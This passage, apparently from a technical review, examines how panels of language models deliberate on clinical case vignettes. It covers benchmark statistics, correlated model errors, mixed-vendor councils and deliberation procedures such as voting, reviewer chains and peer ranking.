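John Peabody and colleagues compared vignettes with visits by actors posing as patients, using 20 doctors and eight cases, in *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000). The doctors met 76.2% of the quality criteria with the actors, 71.0% on the vignettes and 65.6% according to the medical records of the actors' visits. A larger study of 116 doctors found 73% with actors, 68% on vignettes and 63% from records, according to UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure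 quality* (2004). In these American clinics, vignettes slightly underestimated the quality of care but were more accurate than the records.

Later work elsewhere found much larger gaps in the opposite direction, with doctors doing better on vignettes than in practice, a difference researchers call the know-do gap. Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, sent doctors actors posing as patients with classic symptoms of tuberculosis. Doctors managed 41% of the 274 visits correctly, even by a lenient standard. The same doctors' rate was 45 percentage points higher on a vignette about the same patient. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reported a gap of 62 points in Delhi for ordering the right tests.

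Even when the averages are close, a vignette may not predict what an individual doctor does. *The know-do gap in sick child care in Ethiopia* reports that health workers knew 39% of the recommended steps and carried out 34%. But the two scores correlated poorly, and about a third of the workers did better in practice than on the vignette. *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2022) compared computer cases with actor visits in seven Chinese cities. Agreement on diagnosis was 0.32 on a weighted kappa scale, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement on the choice of tests was about zero, perhaps partly because the software made doctors search for many options by keyword.

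These results don't transfer directly to models, which don't skip questions when a clinic is busy. A model's know-do gap is more likely to arise when nobody enters an important finding or when a doctor ignores good advice. In a randomized study of 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that the physicians often left out appropriate recommendations the AI had given them. A council's advantage on vignettes could shrink in patient care for the same reason.

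Doctors also disagree about the right answer. Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud (2015), in *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, gave 30 French obstetricians vignettes about severe bleeding after childbirth, some of them disguised versions of the obstetricians' own past cases. Their final choice of treatment matched what they had done in 82% of their own cases, but matched what the treating doctor had done in only 48% of their colleagues' cases. This is good evidence that vignettes can reflect real practice, but also a reason to distrust one doctor's management plan as the only correct answer. NOHARM offers some protection by requiring several specialists to approve the advice.

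### What 100 cases can show

Both sets have 100 separate cases, which is enough to reveal large differences but not small ones. If a council gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right, the usual approximation for the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} \approx 0.059,$$

or about 6 percentage points either way. Its accuracy on a large number of similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%.

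Published intervals can look more precise than this. Sevgi and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.0% for AMIE, with an interval from 78.7% to 87.0%. That is about the width 300 independent answers would give, but AMIE answered only 100 vignettes, each of which went to three ophthalmologists. With 100 answers, the interval would run from about 76% to 90%.

A council and its members answer the same cases, so it is fairer to compare them only on the cases where they differ. A rescue is a case that the council gets right and the member gets wrong, and a loss is the reverse. Suppose a member gets 90 of 100 cases right and the council gets 94, with six rescues and two losses. If rescues and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time. A study would need roughly 390 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this kind.

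A very strong member makes the problem worse, as saturation does on exams, because it leaves few errors to correct. If the best member gets 95 of 100 cases right, even a perfect council can correct only five errors, too few for a statistically significant gain. Gains over the average member are easier to detect because the average member makes more errors. Even so, Misaghi and colleagues found that their council of flagship commercial models beat its members' average diagnostic accuracy by 4.25 points, with an interval from 0.45 to 8.05, which barely excludes zero.

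NOHARM's variants add less precision than their number suggests, because a model that mishandles a case tends to mishandle its variants too. Wu and colleagues report a correlation within cases of between 0.5 and 0.85. With 11 versions of each case and a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent cases is

$$\frac{1100}{1 + 10\rho},$$

which gives between about 116 and 183. Wu and colleagues allow for this by treating each original case and its variants as one unit when they calculate their intervals.

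Severe harm is even harder to measure. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of NOHARM's cases, so a severe omission is possible in only about that share. If a council made no severe errors in 100 cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, since a system with that rate would make no severe errors in 100 independent cases about 5% of the time.

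## Choosing the members

A council can correct a member's mistake on a case only if another member, or the chair, does better on that case. Someone choosing members therefore needs to know how often each candidate is right and whether the candidates fail on the same cases.

### What independence is worth

Suppose three members each get 80% of diagnoses right, their mistakes are independent, and the council takes the majority answer. The majority is right when all three members are right or exactly two are:

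$$0.8^3 + 3(0.8)^2(0.2) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.$$

If three members are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Adding more such members would push that figure towards 100%, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem. But if the three always err on the same cases, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and two of the members add no accuracy.

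Real models fall somewhere in between. Suppose every member gets the same 10% of cases wrong, and their other mistakes are independent. If each member is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 86.9% of the time, and adding members cannot raise this above 90%.

When members differ in accuracy, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best member alone. For example, if one member is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.4% of the time, even with fully independent errors.

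These calculations apply to votes between one right answer and one wrong answer. On open questions, the wrong votes can be split among several answers, so the right one may win with less than half the votes. In a discussion, one member may also persuade the others, or the chair may write an answer that no member gave.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, when random picking would give 33%. Agreement rose by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation in either model's accuracy. After adjusting for accuracy, it was only about 2 points higher for models from the same company. This complicates choosing a council, because the strongest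 candidates tend to make the most similar mistakes. Faulty questions may explain part of this pattern, since strong models get few sound questions wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this overlap into a number of independent votes. For $k$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

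Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. A majority vote of independent models of the same quality would have been about 94% accurate. The real panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The test was not medical, and the people who labelled the items showed medium or high disagreement on two-thirds of them, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

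Multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every model in a council will be wrong on case vignettes, which are open-ended questions. In one experiment for *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave a set of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, the models never all missed the same question. Without them, every model missed the same 10 questions, or 12.7% (95% interval 6% to 22%). A weak model can guess the right option by luck, but it will seldom guess the right free-text answer.

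In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had four groups of three models vote on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. When the models worked from memory, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions on average. Across all the conditions tested, the groups were on average slightly less accurate than their best member and made slightly more high-risk errors, meaning wrong choices that could plausibly cause harm, delay or major mismanagement. One trio, with models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral, got 27 questions wrong. All three members chose the same wrong answer on nine of them, so a doctor relying on agreement would have had no warning of those errors. High confidence is not much help either. In a small exploratory test reported in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models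 from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared.

There is some evidence, however, that leading models differ enough for one to correct another, though they differ much less than independent members would. Yan and colleagues listed the 100 cases on which each leading model did worst in *LiveMedBench*, which uses open medical questions. The overlap between two models' lists averaged 0.24 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of cases on both lists by the number on either. They call this overlap low and conclude that each model has its own gaps. But at 0.24, two lists of 100 share about 39 cases, whereas random lists from 2,756 cases would share about four.

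Recognizing the right answer when some member has it may be the harder problem. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,076 medical exam and research questions. The best model got 88.3% right, and on only 3.5% of the questions were all 12 wrong. A perfect method of choosing among their answers would therefore have scored 96.5%, but a majority vote scored 88.0%. Even the best possible committee, four models chosen with the correct answers known, scored only 89.4%, at 3.1 times the cost of the best single model.

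Chen turns this gap into a test that a builder can run before constructing anything. Let $a_{\text{best}}$ be the best member's accuracy and $\beta$ the share of cases that every member gets wrong. A council that picks one of its members' answers can then gain at most

$$(1-\beta) - a_{\text{best}}$$

over the best member. If the best candidate gets 90 of 100 vignettes right and all the candidates miss six, the most a vote could add is four cases. The builder has to count $\beta$ directly, because Chen shows that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine it. The limit doesn't bind a chair that writes a new answer, and it is less useful for management plans, where a chair can combine one member's urgent referral with another's drug dose.

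### A test of mixed companies

In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether members should come from different companies. They gave cases to OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, each working alone, in councils of three copies of one model, and in a council with one of each. The members had the same instructions and no assigned roles. They spoke in a fixed order, read the whole conversation, and ended each turn with a ranked list of diagnoses. A chair gave feedback, ended the discussion within 13 turns and wrote the final list. In all the main experiments, o4-mini was the chair.

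The researchers took cases from two collections, RareBench and DiagnosisArena. RareBench is a benchmark of rare diseases, and they used 498 cases from three of its sets, MME, HMS and LIRICAL. Each case lists the patient's findings without a written story, and the researchers asked for ten diagnoses. DiagnosisArena is closer to a set of vignettes, with full case reports from leading journals. The researchers used the 165 reports published in 2024 and asked for five diagnoses. The table gives the percentage of cases with the right diagnosis in first place or anywhere on the list.

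| Arrangement | RareBench, first | RareBench, top ten | DiagnosisArena, first | DiagnosisArena, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 31.8 | 53.1 | 32.1 | 46.1 |
| Gemini alone | 37.6 | 56.4 | 20.0 | 31.5 |
| Claude alone | 29.4 | 55.4 | 19.4 | 29.7 |
| Three o4-mini | 32.7 | 52.3 | 35.8 | 47.9 |
| Three Gemini | 36.6 | 51.9 | 33.9 | 44.2 |
| Three Claude | 33.3 | 57.1 | 32.7 | 45.5 |
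| One of each | 39.3 | 61.4 | 36.4 | 49.1 |

The mixed council has the highest score in every column, but some margins are tiny. On DiagnosisArena, it put the right diagnosis first in 60 cases, compared with 59 for three copies of o4-mini. On RareBench, it led Gemini alone by about five cases across the three sets combined, slightly less than the table suggests. Its top-ten lead was larger, at about 25 cases. So mixing models from different companies did more to get the right diagnosis onto the list than to put it first.

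The comparison is harder to interpret because o4-mini chaired every council, which meant the "single-vendor" Gemini and Claude councils each contained models from two companies. On DiagnosisArena, three Geminis with an o4-mini chair scored 33.9%, while Gemini alone scored 20.0% and o4-mini alone 32.1%. Much of the improvement over Gemini alone may come from the chair's own knowledge. The choice of chair made a large difference when Yuan and colleagues varied it on the 40 MME cases. Three copies of o4-mini put the right diagnosis first in 15% of cases with an o4-mini chair and 32.5% with a Gemini chair. The mixed council scored 40% to 42.5% under all three chairs and always beat the single-vendor councils. This is the study's best evidence for mixing vendors, though it comes from 40 cases.

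Grading is another weakness, because o4-mini was also the main judge of whether a diagnosis was correct. When a program that matches disease names graded the answers instead, the mixed council still had the highest accuracy for first-place diagnoses in each of the three RareBench sets. On HMS, however, three copies of o4-mini included the correct diagnosis in their top ten more often than the mixed council did, at 75.9% to 72.4%.

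Yuan and colleagues explain the gains by looking at which cases each arrangement got right. On MME, counting the top ten, they report that the mixed council got 22.5% of cases right that the best single model had missed, and lost none that the model had right. These figures fit Claude, which got 42.5% alone, but Gemini was the best single model on this measure, with 47.5%. Against Gemini, the council's net gain was seven cases out of 40. In the other comparisons, the council lost between 6.8% and 14.1% of cases that the baseline had right, and on HMS it lost as many cases as it gained over three copies of o4-mini.

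On MME, the three-Gemini council got 19 cases right and the three-Claude council 23, with 18 cases in common (a Jaccard index of 0.75). The o4-mini council got only 14 right, but the Claude council missed half of these. On these cases, a builder who had a Google or Anthropic model would therefore have gained more variety by adding the weaker o4-mini than by adding the other company's model. The mixed council also got right ten of the 14 cases that the o4-mini council had right.

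A council can correct a model's mistake or discard its right answer, as two cases show. In the first, the case description listed three findings: a small jaw with related defects, a high palate and an abnormal chest shape. O4-mini missed the correct diagnosis, cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, but Gemini suggested it and the council ranked it first. The reasoning was flawed, however, because members had mentioned gaps in the ribs only as a feature of the syndrome, and Gemini later treated them as a finding in this patient. The chair then cited the gaps as the basis for the diagnosis. In the second case, o4-mini correctly ranked a kidney disease first, but Gemini and Claude favoured hormonal and metabolic causes. O4-mini deferred to them, and the final list omitted the kidney disease.

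None of the arrangements was a simple vote, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from exchanging arguments rather than from pooling three different lists.

### Different companies or different roles

A panel in which one model plays every role is easier to run than a panel of different models. The hospital needs one contract, sends patient data to one company, and can use its strongest model throughout. Assigning roles can also direct attention, for example by having one member look only for missing urgent treatment, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

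When candidates are about equally accurate, the evidence favours combining different models over sampling one model repeatedly. Chen compared three models of similar accuracy with three samples from the best of them, and the three models together were more accurate by 2.7 points on average. On a mathematics benchmark where the models' errors overlapped more, the advantage was smaller and not significant. Wu and colleagues' results on NOHARM also favour mixing models from different organizations. Yuan and colleagues deliberately left out roles, so their study can't show whether a well-designed set of roles would have done as well.

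Whether models come from different companies is only a rough guide to how much their errors differ. In the radiology study by Wind and colleagues, three Qwen models of different sizes all chose the same wrong option on 7.5% of questions, compared with 7.0% for a trio from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. A council builder would learn more from running the candidates on the same vignettes and counting the cases that all of them miss.

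### Strength and number

Mixing strong and weak models is risky if the council votes. Chen tried all 455 possible trios from 15 models, and the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. Weaker members also weakened the contribution of a strong one in the ophthalmology councils of Misaghi and colleagues.

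Yuan and colleagues argue that weak members do less harm in a discussion. On DiagnosisArena, Gemini and Claude each scored about 20% alone, but the council that included them beat o4-mini. The argument is weaker than it looks, because o4-mini, the strong model, also chaired the council, and a council made up entirely of o4-mini did almost as well. The argument is more convincing for long lists of diagnoses, where a weak member can add a candidate without removing another member's.

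Giving better members more weight also reduces the danger. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined the answers of five older models on 2,133 vignettes, without any discussion between the models. They matched differently worded diagnoses to standard medical codes, then weighted each diagnosis by its rank and by the model's past accuracy. The five models together included the right diagnosis in their top five more often than any single model did, but ranked it first only about as often as the best one. RareBench showed the same pattern on a much smaller set of cases. When a model missed the diagnosis entirely, an individual physician still listed it in 30% to 38% of cases.

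Returns diminish quickly as the council grows. In Kohli's panel, five models supplied 1.96 of the 2.18 effective votes, and at that level of correlation even an unlimited number of models could not supply more than about 2.6. Asking all 12 models in the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal cost 10.2 times as much as asking the best one and was slightly less accurate. Three to five members is a sensible starting range, and each added model is worth including only if it produces more rescues than losses on cases that weren't used to choose it.

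### A fixed panel or one assembled for the case

A fixed panel is easier to test because the same members review every case. Assembling a panel for each case could save money on simple cases and bring relevant expertise to difficult ones. But in the two best-known medical systems that do this, the members are normally copies of one model with different instructions.

Kim, Park and colleagues presented the earlier system, MDAgents, in 2024. A moderator first rates the question's complexity as low, moderate or high. A simple question goes to one model acting as a primary-care doctor. For a moderate one, a recruiter picks specialist roles, and the specialists discuss the question until they agree or run out of rounds. A complex one passes through several teams in turn, each of which writes a report for the next. Simple questions took an average of 15 seconds, and complex ones took 226 seconds.

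MDAgents had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks, but these results are little evidence of how well it would handle vignettes. Several of the benchmarks, including MedQA and MedBullets, consist of exam or exam-preparation questions, and others use questions about images or video. Each test used only 50 questions. On MedQA, MDAgents scored 88.7% and the best single-model method 83.9%, a difference of two or three questions. Recruitment also doesn't account for all of MDAgents' performance, since adding a moderator's review and outside medical information to the group discussions raised accuracy by 11.8% on average.

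*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a newer system called CAMP. A model acting as the attending physician reads the patient's record, gives an initial verdict on each possible diagnosis, and recruits three specialists with instructions on what to examine. For a patient with an unsteady walk and a neck artery that didn't show up on a scan, the attending might recruit a neurologist and point to both findings. The specialists each vote to keep or refuse every diagnosis, or stay neutral if it falls outside their specialty. If those who take a side agree and outnumber the neutral votes, their verdict stands. If most votes are neutral, the attending's initial verdict applies. If the specialists disagree, the attending weighs their evidence and may side with the minority.

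Lu and colleagues tested CAMP on 2,000 hospital records with the discharge diagnoses removed. The models had to pick the true diagnoses from a list that also contained false ones, whereas an open vignette would require them to propose diagnoses themselves. The table shows macro F1, a score out of 100 that falls when models miss true diagnoses or accept false ones.

| Underlying model | Single model | Majority vote | CAMP |
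|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.7 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.1 | 78.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.0 | not tested | 91.3 |

With Llama, voting alone produced most of the gain. With Gemma, two simpler systems scored slightly higher than CAMP. One of them, MedAgents, used fixed specialties, but its voting rules also differ from CAMP's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing specialists for each case. CAMP's choices were at least plausible, with psychiatric patients getting a psychiatrist in 70% of assignments. In a smaller test on 200 records, the score rose from 64.8 with one specialist to 69.0 with three, and adding up to four more didn't improve it further.

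The benefit was smallest for GPT-5.4, the strongest model. CAMP raised its share of records with exactly the right set of diagnoses from 74.65% to 75.65%, or 20 more records out of 2,000. Lu and colleagues report token use only for Llama, where CAMP used about eight times as many tokens as a single answer.

Choosing among different models for each case is harder still. Chen tested programs that tried to predict which of 15 models would answer a general question best. The best program reached 90.6% accuracy, while always using the best single model reached 90.1%. A language model given the same task and a description of each candidate's strengths picked the best overall model every time. Until someone shows that choosing members for each case works better than this on vignettes, a small fixed panel is safer, and its results are much easier to check.

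## Running the deliberation, from separate answers to one

After picking the cases and the members, a builder still has to decide which answers each member may read, how often it may revise its own, and who writes the joint answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) divides the rules for reaching a decision into two families. Voting picks one of the existing answers, while in consensus methods the members keep refining answers until they agree. This difference matters for management plans because a vote can't add a missing step to the plan it picks.

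The table compares five procedures for a council of four. A call is one request to one model. Calls that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so a procedure can have more calls than waits.

| Procedure | What a member reads | When it stops | Calls | Waits in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The case | After one answer each | 4 | 1 |
| Facilitated rounds | The case, then a summary of the disagreements | At agreement or a round limit | 4, plus 5 per extra round | 1, plus 2 per extra round |
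| Supervised discussion | The case and the conversation so far | At agreement or a turn limit | 1 per turn | 1 per turn |
| Reviewer chain | The case and the latest version of the answer | After the last reviewer | 4 | 4 |
| Peer ranking with a chair | The case, then all four answers | When the chair has written | 9 | 3 |

### Majority vote

After the members answer separately, a program or a separate model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the largest group wins. For example, "temporal arteritis" counts as a vote for giant cell arteritis. In a council of four, using a model to group the answers adds a fifth call, which can't start until the members have answered. Four members can also split two against two, so the builder needs a tie-breaking rule before the first case, such as following the member with the best record.

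Repeated sampling, which researchers also call self-consistency, is the same procedure with several answers from one model.

### Facilitated rounds

In the exam council of Shaikh and colleagues, members answered again after each summary from the facilitator. Other designs differ in what members read between rounds.

In *PHO-Agents*, a system for predicting health outcomes, two doctor agents each send a leader a prediction and an explanation. The leader merges them into one report and sends it back to both. The cycle ends when the report stops changing, or after three rounds.

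Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Debating Multi-Agent System for Similar Disease Diagnosis*, add a step before the exchange in which members who chose the same diagnosis pool their reasons in a joint report. Each group then reads the other groups' reports and can look up facts, such as the symptoms of a rival disease, before its members decide whether to change their answers. Members know which diagnoses are under discussion but not how many members support each one, which reduces the pressure to conform. The debate ends when all members vote for the same disease. If the diseases stay tied for more than three rounds in a row, a new member casts the deciding vote.

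About 72% of these debates reached full agreement within the ten-turn limit, so a builder will probably need a rule for settling the rest. Agreement was easy to detect because the cases were multiple-choice questions. On an open vignette, a facilitator with too loose a standard for agreement will end the discussion while the plans still differ on something important.

### Supervised discussion

The members talk in turn under a supervisor that acts as chair, as in the councils of Yuan and colleagues. *Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system of this kind, Multi-Agent Conversation. It worked best with four doctor agents and a supervisor, all running on GPT-4, which makes it a role-played panel.

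In a test on 302 cases of rare disease, the panel's most likely diagnosis at the first consultation was right in 34.11% of cases, compared with 19.65% for GPT-4 alone and 16.23% for GPT-3.5, according to *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*. *CPS-Net (Collaborating Physicians in Silico Network)* cites the same study as finding that the panel's suggestions for tests were rated helpful 78.26% of the time. The panel did much better than GPT-4 alone but still got about two-thirds of the first diagnoses wrong, and both GPT models are now old.

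Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications*, give a precise stopping rule. Their panel estimates the risk of stroke, cerebral haemorrhage, paraplegia or coma after emergency surgery for a tear in the aorta. For each patient:

1. The supervisor presents the case to a cardiovascular surgeon, an anaesthetist and a neurologist, all played by the same model. Nothing carries over from earlier patients.
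2. Each specialist gives a probability and a reason.
3. The supervisor coordinates the exchange until the highest and lowest estimates are no more than 0.1 apart, or until 17 rounds have passed.
4. The supervisor reports the average probability and a summary of the reasons.

If the three estimates were 0.22, 0.27 and 0.31, for example, the discussion would stop and the answer would be about 0.27. A program can check this rule. There is no comparable measure of how close two management plans are, so on vignettes the supervisor usually decides for itself when the members agree.

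### Reviewer chain

Each reviewer in a chain reads the vignette and the latest version of the answer, and the last version is the council's answer. For the woman with suspected giant cell arteritis, the first model might name the disease and order the blood tests, the second might add the steroids, and the third might remove an inappropriate drug. A chain handles plans well because each reviewer can add or delete a single step and leave the rest alone. But the third model could also delete the steroids, and a fourth would then have no record of them unless the builder passed on the earlier versions. The last reviewer has as much power over the final answer as a chair, so the order of the models matters.

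### Peer ranking with a chair

VentureBeat reports that Karpathy wrote the original code quickly, largely with AI assistants, because he wanted to read a book with a committee of models. He said he would not support the code, so a hospital that adopts it has to do its own testing and maintenance.

The version that Misaghi and colleagues used has four members and three stages.

All four members receive the vignette at the same time and return their diagnoses and five next steps without seeing one another's answers.

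For the anonymous review, a program labels the answers A to D and removes the models' names. Each member then reads the vignette and all four answers, including its own. It is prompted to explain each answer's strengths and weaknesses, then rank the answers from best to worst in a fixed format that a program can read.

**Synthesis.** The chair reads the vignette, the four answers and the four reviews. It is prompted to combine the best parts of the highly ranked answers, include points the members agree on, and give more weight to higher-ranked ideas. Where the members disagree, it should favour the higher-ranked view. It must write as a single expert clinician and not mention the council.

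The chair is also one of the four members, so it has already answered the case and reviewed its own answer before it writes the final one. Misaghi and colleagues chose the member ranked highest on LMArena, which measures user preference rather than medical skill.

#### A worked example

Suppose all four members correctly diagnose giant cell arteritis. Answers A, B and D recommend blood tests, then steroids only if the results show inflammation. Answer C recommends starting steroids immediately but omits the ultrasound and lists its steps in a muddled order. The members rank the answers as follows (1 is best, and the rankings are invented).

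| Reviewer | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Member B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Member C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Member D | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Answer A wins clearly, and C's only good ranking came from the member that wrote it. Without members' rankings of their own answers, C's average worsens to 3.67, level with D. Hiding the names stops members from favouring a well-known company's model, but a member may still recognize its own reasoning and prefer it.

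Under its instructions, the chair should take A's plan and wait for the blood results. But under the British guideline, no test may delay the steroids, so the council would give dangerous advice even though one member had the right answer. The chair can still avoid this mistake because it has the vignette and can read member C's review, which may explain that the patient could go blind while waiting for the results. Whether it does depends on how it weighs a good argument against three poor rankings. A builder could make the right choice more likely by telling the chair to check every urgent step against the case, no matter how low the answer containing that step ranks.

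Karpathy's original prompt doesn't include the rule about favouring higher-ranked views. He only asks the chair to consider the answers, the rankings, and any patterns of agreement or disagreement. The original code also computes the average ranks but doesn't send them to the chair, so the chair has to work out the overall preference from four long reviews.

The answer format also limits what the chair can include. Four plans of five steps can contain up to 20 different recommendations, but the chair may keep only five, each in one sentence. Misaghi and colleagues kept the council's answer in the same format as the members' so that the judge model could not tell them apart. A hospital would not need to hide which answer came from the council, so it could allow the chair more steps and have it report serious disagreements to the doctor.

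#### Details in the code

Three details of Karpathy's code could distort a test on medical cases without producing an error message. The code assigns letters to the answers in the order the members are listed, so if reviewers tend to favour the first answer they read, the same member benefits on every case. Shuffling the answers for each reviewer would fix this. If a member fails to reply, the council continues without it, so a "four-member" result may come from three. And if a review lacks the required heading for its ranking, the program uses the order in which the review mentions the answers, which can produce a vote for A because most reviews discuss A first.

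### Cost and delay

The four-member council makes four calls for answers, four for reviews and one for the synthesis, or nine against one for a single model. But the later calls have much longer inputs, so the cost grows more than ninefold. Let the vignette have $V$ tokens, each answer $A$ and each review $R$. Leaving out the fixed instructions, the council reads

$$4V + 4(V + 4A) + (V + 4A + 4R) = 9V + 20A + 4R$$

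tokens and writes $5A + 4R$. One model working alone reads $V$ and writes $A$.

In an invented but plausible example, the vignette is 300 tokens long, each answer 250 and each review 600. The council then reads 10,100 tokens, about 34 times as many as the single model, and writes 3,650, about 15 times as many. If all the models have the same prices, and a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the council costs about 18 times as much as one answer. These figures change for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, since providers usually charge for that text too.

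Adding members quickly increases the amount of reading in the review stage. A council of $n$ members needs $2n + 1$ calls, and each of the $n$ reviewers reads $n$ answers. Going from four members to eight roughly doubles the number of calls, from 9 to 17, but quadruples the number of answers read during review, from 16 to 64.

The council's three stages also have to run in sequence, because no review can start until every answer is in, and the chair can't start until every review is in. The first two stages each last as long as the slowest member takes. Suppose three members, including the chair, need 20 seconds for each task and the fourth needs 60. The council then takes $60 + 60 + 20 = 140$ seconds, while the chair alone would have answered in 20. Dropping the slow member would cut the council's time to 60 seconds. A two-minute wait is acceptable for a general practitioner deciding on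 a same-day referral, but too long for a team treating a patient in shock. Misaghi and colleagues make a similar point about time-sensitive work, and doubt that a council is worth the extra delay, cost and engineering when one model already performs near the ceiling.

More calls don't guarantee a better answer. *Sparse Multi-Stage Expert-Agent Routing for Complex Clinical Reasoning* (2026) compares three designs on 200 real cases from hospital team meetings, with clinicians checking the diagnoses. A new design that consults only the specialists it predicts it will need got 183 right with about five calls per case. MDAgents, which sorts questions by complexity, got 174 right with about seven calls. MedAgents, which uses fixed specialties, made the most calls, about 17, and got the fewest right, 166. The new design's nine-case lead over MDAgents could be chance, depending on how many cases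 each of the two got right that the other got wrong.

The number of model calls also affects which comparisons are fair. The builder of a council that uses nine calls could instead use them to get nine separate answers and take a vote, so outperforming a single answer is only weak evidence that deliberation helps.

### Whether discussion adds anything to voting

The effect of discussion is easily confused with the effect of pooling answers, as an early study of different models reading each other's work shows. In *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues (2024) gave 48 vignettes to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model wrote an analysis with three ranked diagnoses and judged whether the patient needed care within a day. Each then read the other two models' analyses and revised its own decisions where needed. A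 fourth model, Llama 3.1 405B, identified the majority view, so that no member would count its own votes. The table shows how many of the 48 vignettes were answered correctly.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis first | 45 | 46 | 34 | 47 |
| Right diagnosis in top three | 47 | 48 | 47 | 48 |
| Right urgency | 44 | 45 | 44 | 44 |

On first-place diagnoses, the three models together beat their average member by 11 percentage points, mostly because Gemini's low score pulled down the average. They got one more case right than Claude, the best member, but one fewer on urgency. Sorich and colleagues did not report a vote on the first answers, but the individual scores imply that at least two of the three models were right from the start on 43 to 48 vignettes, depending on how their errors overlapped. The final score of 47 is within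 that range, so reading the other analyses may have helped, made no difference or done slight harm.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from that of debate. They ran five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, took a majority vote on the first answers, and then let the copies read each other's responses for two, three or five rounds before voting again. On average, the vote before debate was more accurate than the vote after it. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, one copy averaged 72.1% across the seven sets, the first vote 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

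One of the seven sets tests professional medicine, and there the two models gave opposite results. The table shows the percentage of questions right.

| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy (average of five runs) | 78.7 | 74.4 |
| Vote without debate | 79.4 | 82.0 |
| All read all, two rounds | 80.5 | 78.7 |
| All read all, five rounds | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| Central member merges answers, two rounds | 81.6 | 69.5 |
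| Central member merges answers, five rounds | 81.3 | 58.5 |

The percentages fit a set of 272 questions, so Qwen's debates got between three and six more questions right than its vote did. Llama's debates fell behind its vote by a much larger margin, and they did worse the longer they ran. The arrangement with a central member, which most resembles a council with a chair, was the best in the table with Qwen and the worst with Llama. This suggests that a model must be good at merging answers to be a useful chair.

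Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They treat each member's belief as a tally of imaginary votes, to which it adds one vote for every answer it reads. Suppose a member starts with seven votes for giant cell arteritis and three for migraine, and therefore answers "giant cell arteritis" with probability 0.7. It then reads five answers, its own included, each from a copy with the same belief. On average 3.5 of them will say giant cell arteritis, so its expected new belief is

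$$\frac{7 + 5 \times 0.7}{10 + 5} = \frac{10.5}{15} = 0.7.$$

In a single debate the belief may rise as high as 0.80 or fall as low as 0.47, but the average across debates stays the same. This is a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The copies' measured average accuracy also stayed roughly flat from round to round. The martingale model may also explain why a vote after the debate can be worse than a vote before it. A vote helps only when members make different mistakes, and debate makes the copies more alike without making them more accurate.

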